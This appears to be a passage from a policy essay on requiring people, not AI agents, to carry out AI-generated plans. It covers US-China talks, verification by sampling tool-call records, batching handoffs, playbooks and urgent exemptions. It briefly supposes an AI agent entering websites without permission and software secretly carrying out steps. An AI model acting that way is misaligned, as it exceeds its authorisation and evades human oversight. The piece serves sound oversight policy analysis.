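
The United States and China agreed in September to hold talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. Neither government's statement, as printed in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), restricts what AI may do.

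In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said that before the channel can work, each government would have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then need a common threshold for warning each other. He suggested that one trigger could be an AI agent entering websites in either country without permission.

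When Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, they came closer to a restriction. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said they had agreed that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" and that people should always take part in military decisions, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). China's state news agency, as quoted by Rediff, said more vaguely that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. If Bessent's version is right, AI could still carry out a major attack that an officer had approved, and smaller attacks might need no approval. On the same day, Trump said the United States opposed "globalist" regulation of AI, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*.

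An agreement that reserved certain acts for people would be hard to verify. Satellites can find a large data centre, but it looks the same whether its models write plans or carry them out. Inspectors would need records of every tool call that the operator could not alter, and a list of the data centre's outside connections. They could then check a random sample of steps. If software had secretly carried out 5% of all steps, a sample of 60 would include at least one of those about 95% of the time. Sampling helps only if inspectors can tell from the records whether a person or software carried out a step.

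Weapons are even harder to regulate, because a drone that needs a pilot may be physically identical to one that does not, and an army could change the software after the inspectors leave. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American research institute, considers any arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

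### Making human execution cheaper

The charge can be smaller if human executors are less of a handicap. In the kettle game, it has to exceed 6m − 2 million dollars, where m is the share of the movable business that the faster chain wins and $2 million is the net cost of that chain's accidents. Lowering m from 1 to 0.5 cuts the necessary charge from $4 million to $1 million. Quicker handoffs lower m, and they require no inspectors or agreement with foreign governments.

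One way to reduce the reward is for the AI to hand over several plans at once. In the earlier example, each plan took the staff 58 minutes to carry out, including 40 minutes waiting in an inbox. Ten plans sent separately therefore take 580 minutes. If the AI sends all ten in one message, they wait only once and take 220 minutes.

The AI then learns less between steps, but it can often compromise. To find the height at which a kettle's handle cracks, it needed ten drops, and it chose each one after seeing the result of the one before. It could instead ask the technician for several drops at a time.

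| Drops per handoff | Handoffs | Kettles dropped |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 5 | 15 |
| 31 | 2 | 62 |
| 1,023 | 1 | 1,023 |

Three drops divide the remaining range into four parts instead of two, so the test needs half as many handoffs and only five more kettles. A laboratory that waits two weeks for cells to grow between handoffs would gladly buy a few more dishes to reduce the number of handoffs.

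Rehearsal in simulation also saves time by catching bad plans before staff carry them out. Suppose one plan in five fails and the staff have to start again with a new one. If each attempt takes an hour, a successful plan takes 75 minutes on average. If the AI first tries each plan on a copy of the shop's database and catches three quarters of the failures, the average falls to about 63 minutes. Such a test can reveal that a price is below cost, but not that the manufacturer is about to close for two weeks.

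The AI can also write a standing playbook of instructions for situations it expects. Under the retailer's playbook, the pricing team might match a rival's price down to $28 and call a manager below that. The team can read and question the playbook during a quiet week. When the rival cuts its price, an employee can respond in two minutes without waiting for a new plan. Airline crews use checklists for engine failures in much the same way.

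Playbooks have two weaknesses. First, the number of cases grows quickly. Ten independent yes-or-no surprises can combine in 1,024 ways, and no employee will learn a thousand pages. Second, a rule clear enough to follow in two minutes is also easy to automate with an ordinary program, so the playbook could save the retailer time at first and later help it remove the employee.

### Are the losses worth it?

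All of these policies give up some of what agents could produce. Sytsma's model for RAND suggests that an economy without agents could grow several percentage points more slowly, though in that scenario AI is also barred from doing research by itself. A narrower policy would give up much less. If an AI's plan has 1,000 steps and only ten of them could do serious or permanent harm, a government could charge firms for automating those ten and leave the other 990 to agents. If automating a step saves $22.40, the firm would lose $224 in savings instead of $22,400. But a government can only list the dangerous steps it recognises, and a long series of individually harmless steps can still leave the retailer dependent on a single manufacturer.

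Delay can also hurt people directly. A patient may run out of medicine while waiting for a doctor to approve a renewal, and a hacker can empty a database before an employee disconnects it. A law could exempt acts where waiting is the greater danger, much as navies switch a ship's gun to automatic when waiting for a person would be more dangerous. Firms would then have a reason to call more of their work urgent, so the exemption should cover named acts, such as disconnecting a computer, rather than anything a firm considers an emergency.

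In some work, people may be more dangerous than AI agents at carrying out plans. Where accidents are frequent, as on the road, a regulator can compare the records of people and agents and drop the charge once agents do better. Rare disasters leave no useful record, so the outcome depends on which side has to prove its case, as it did for train crews and airline pilots.
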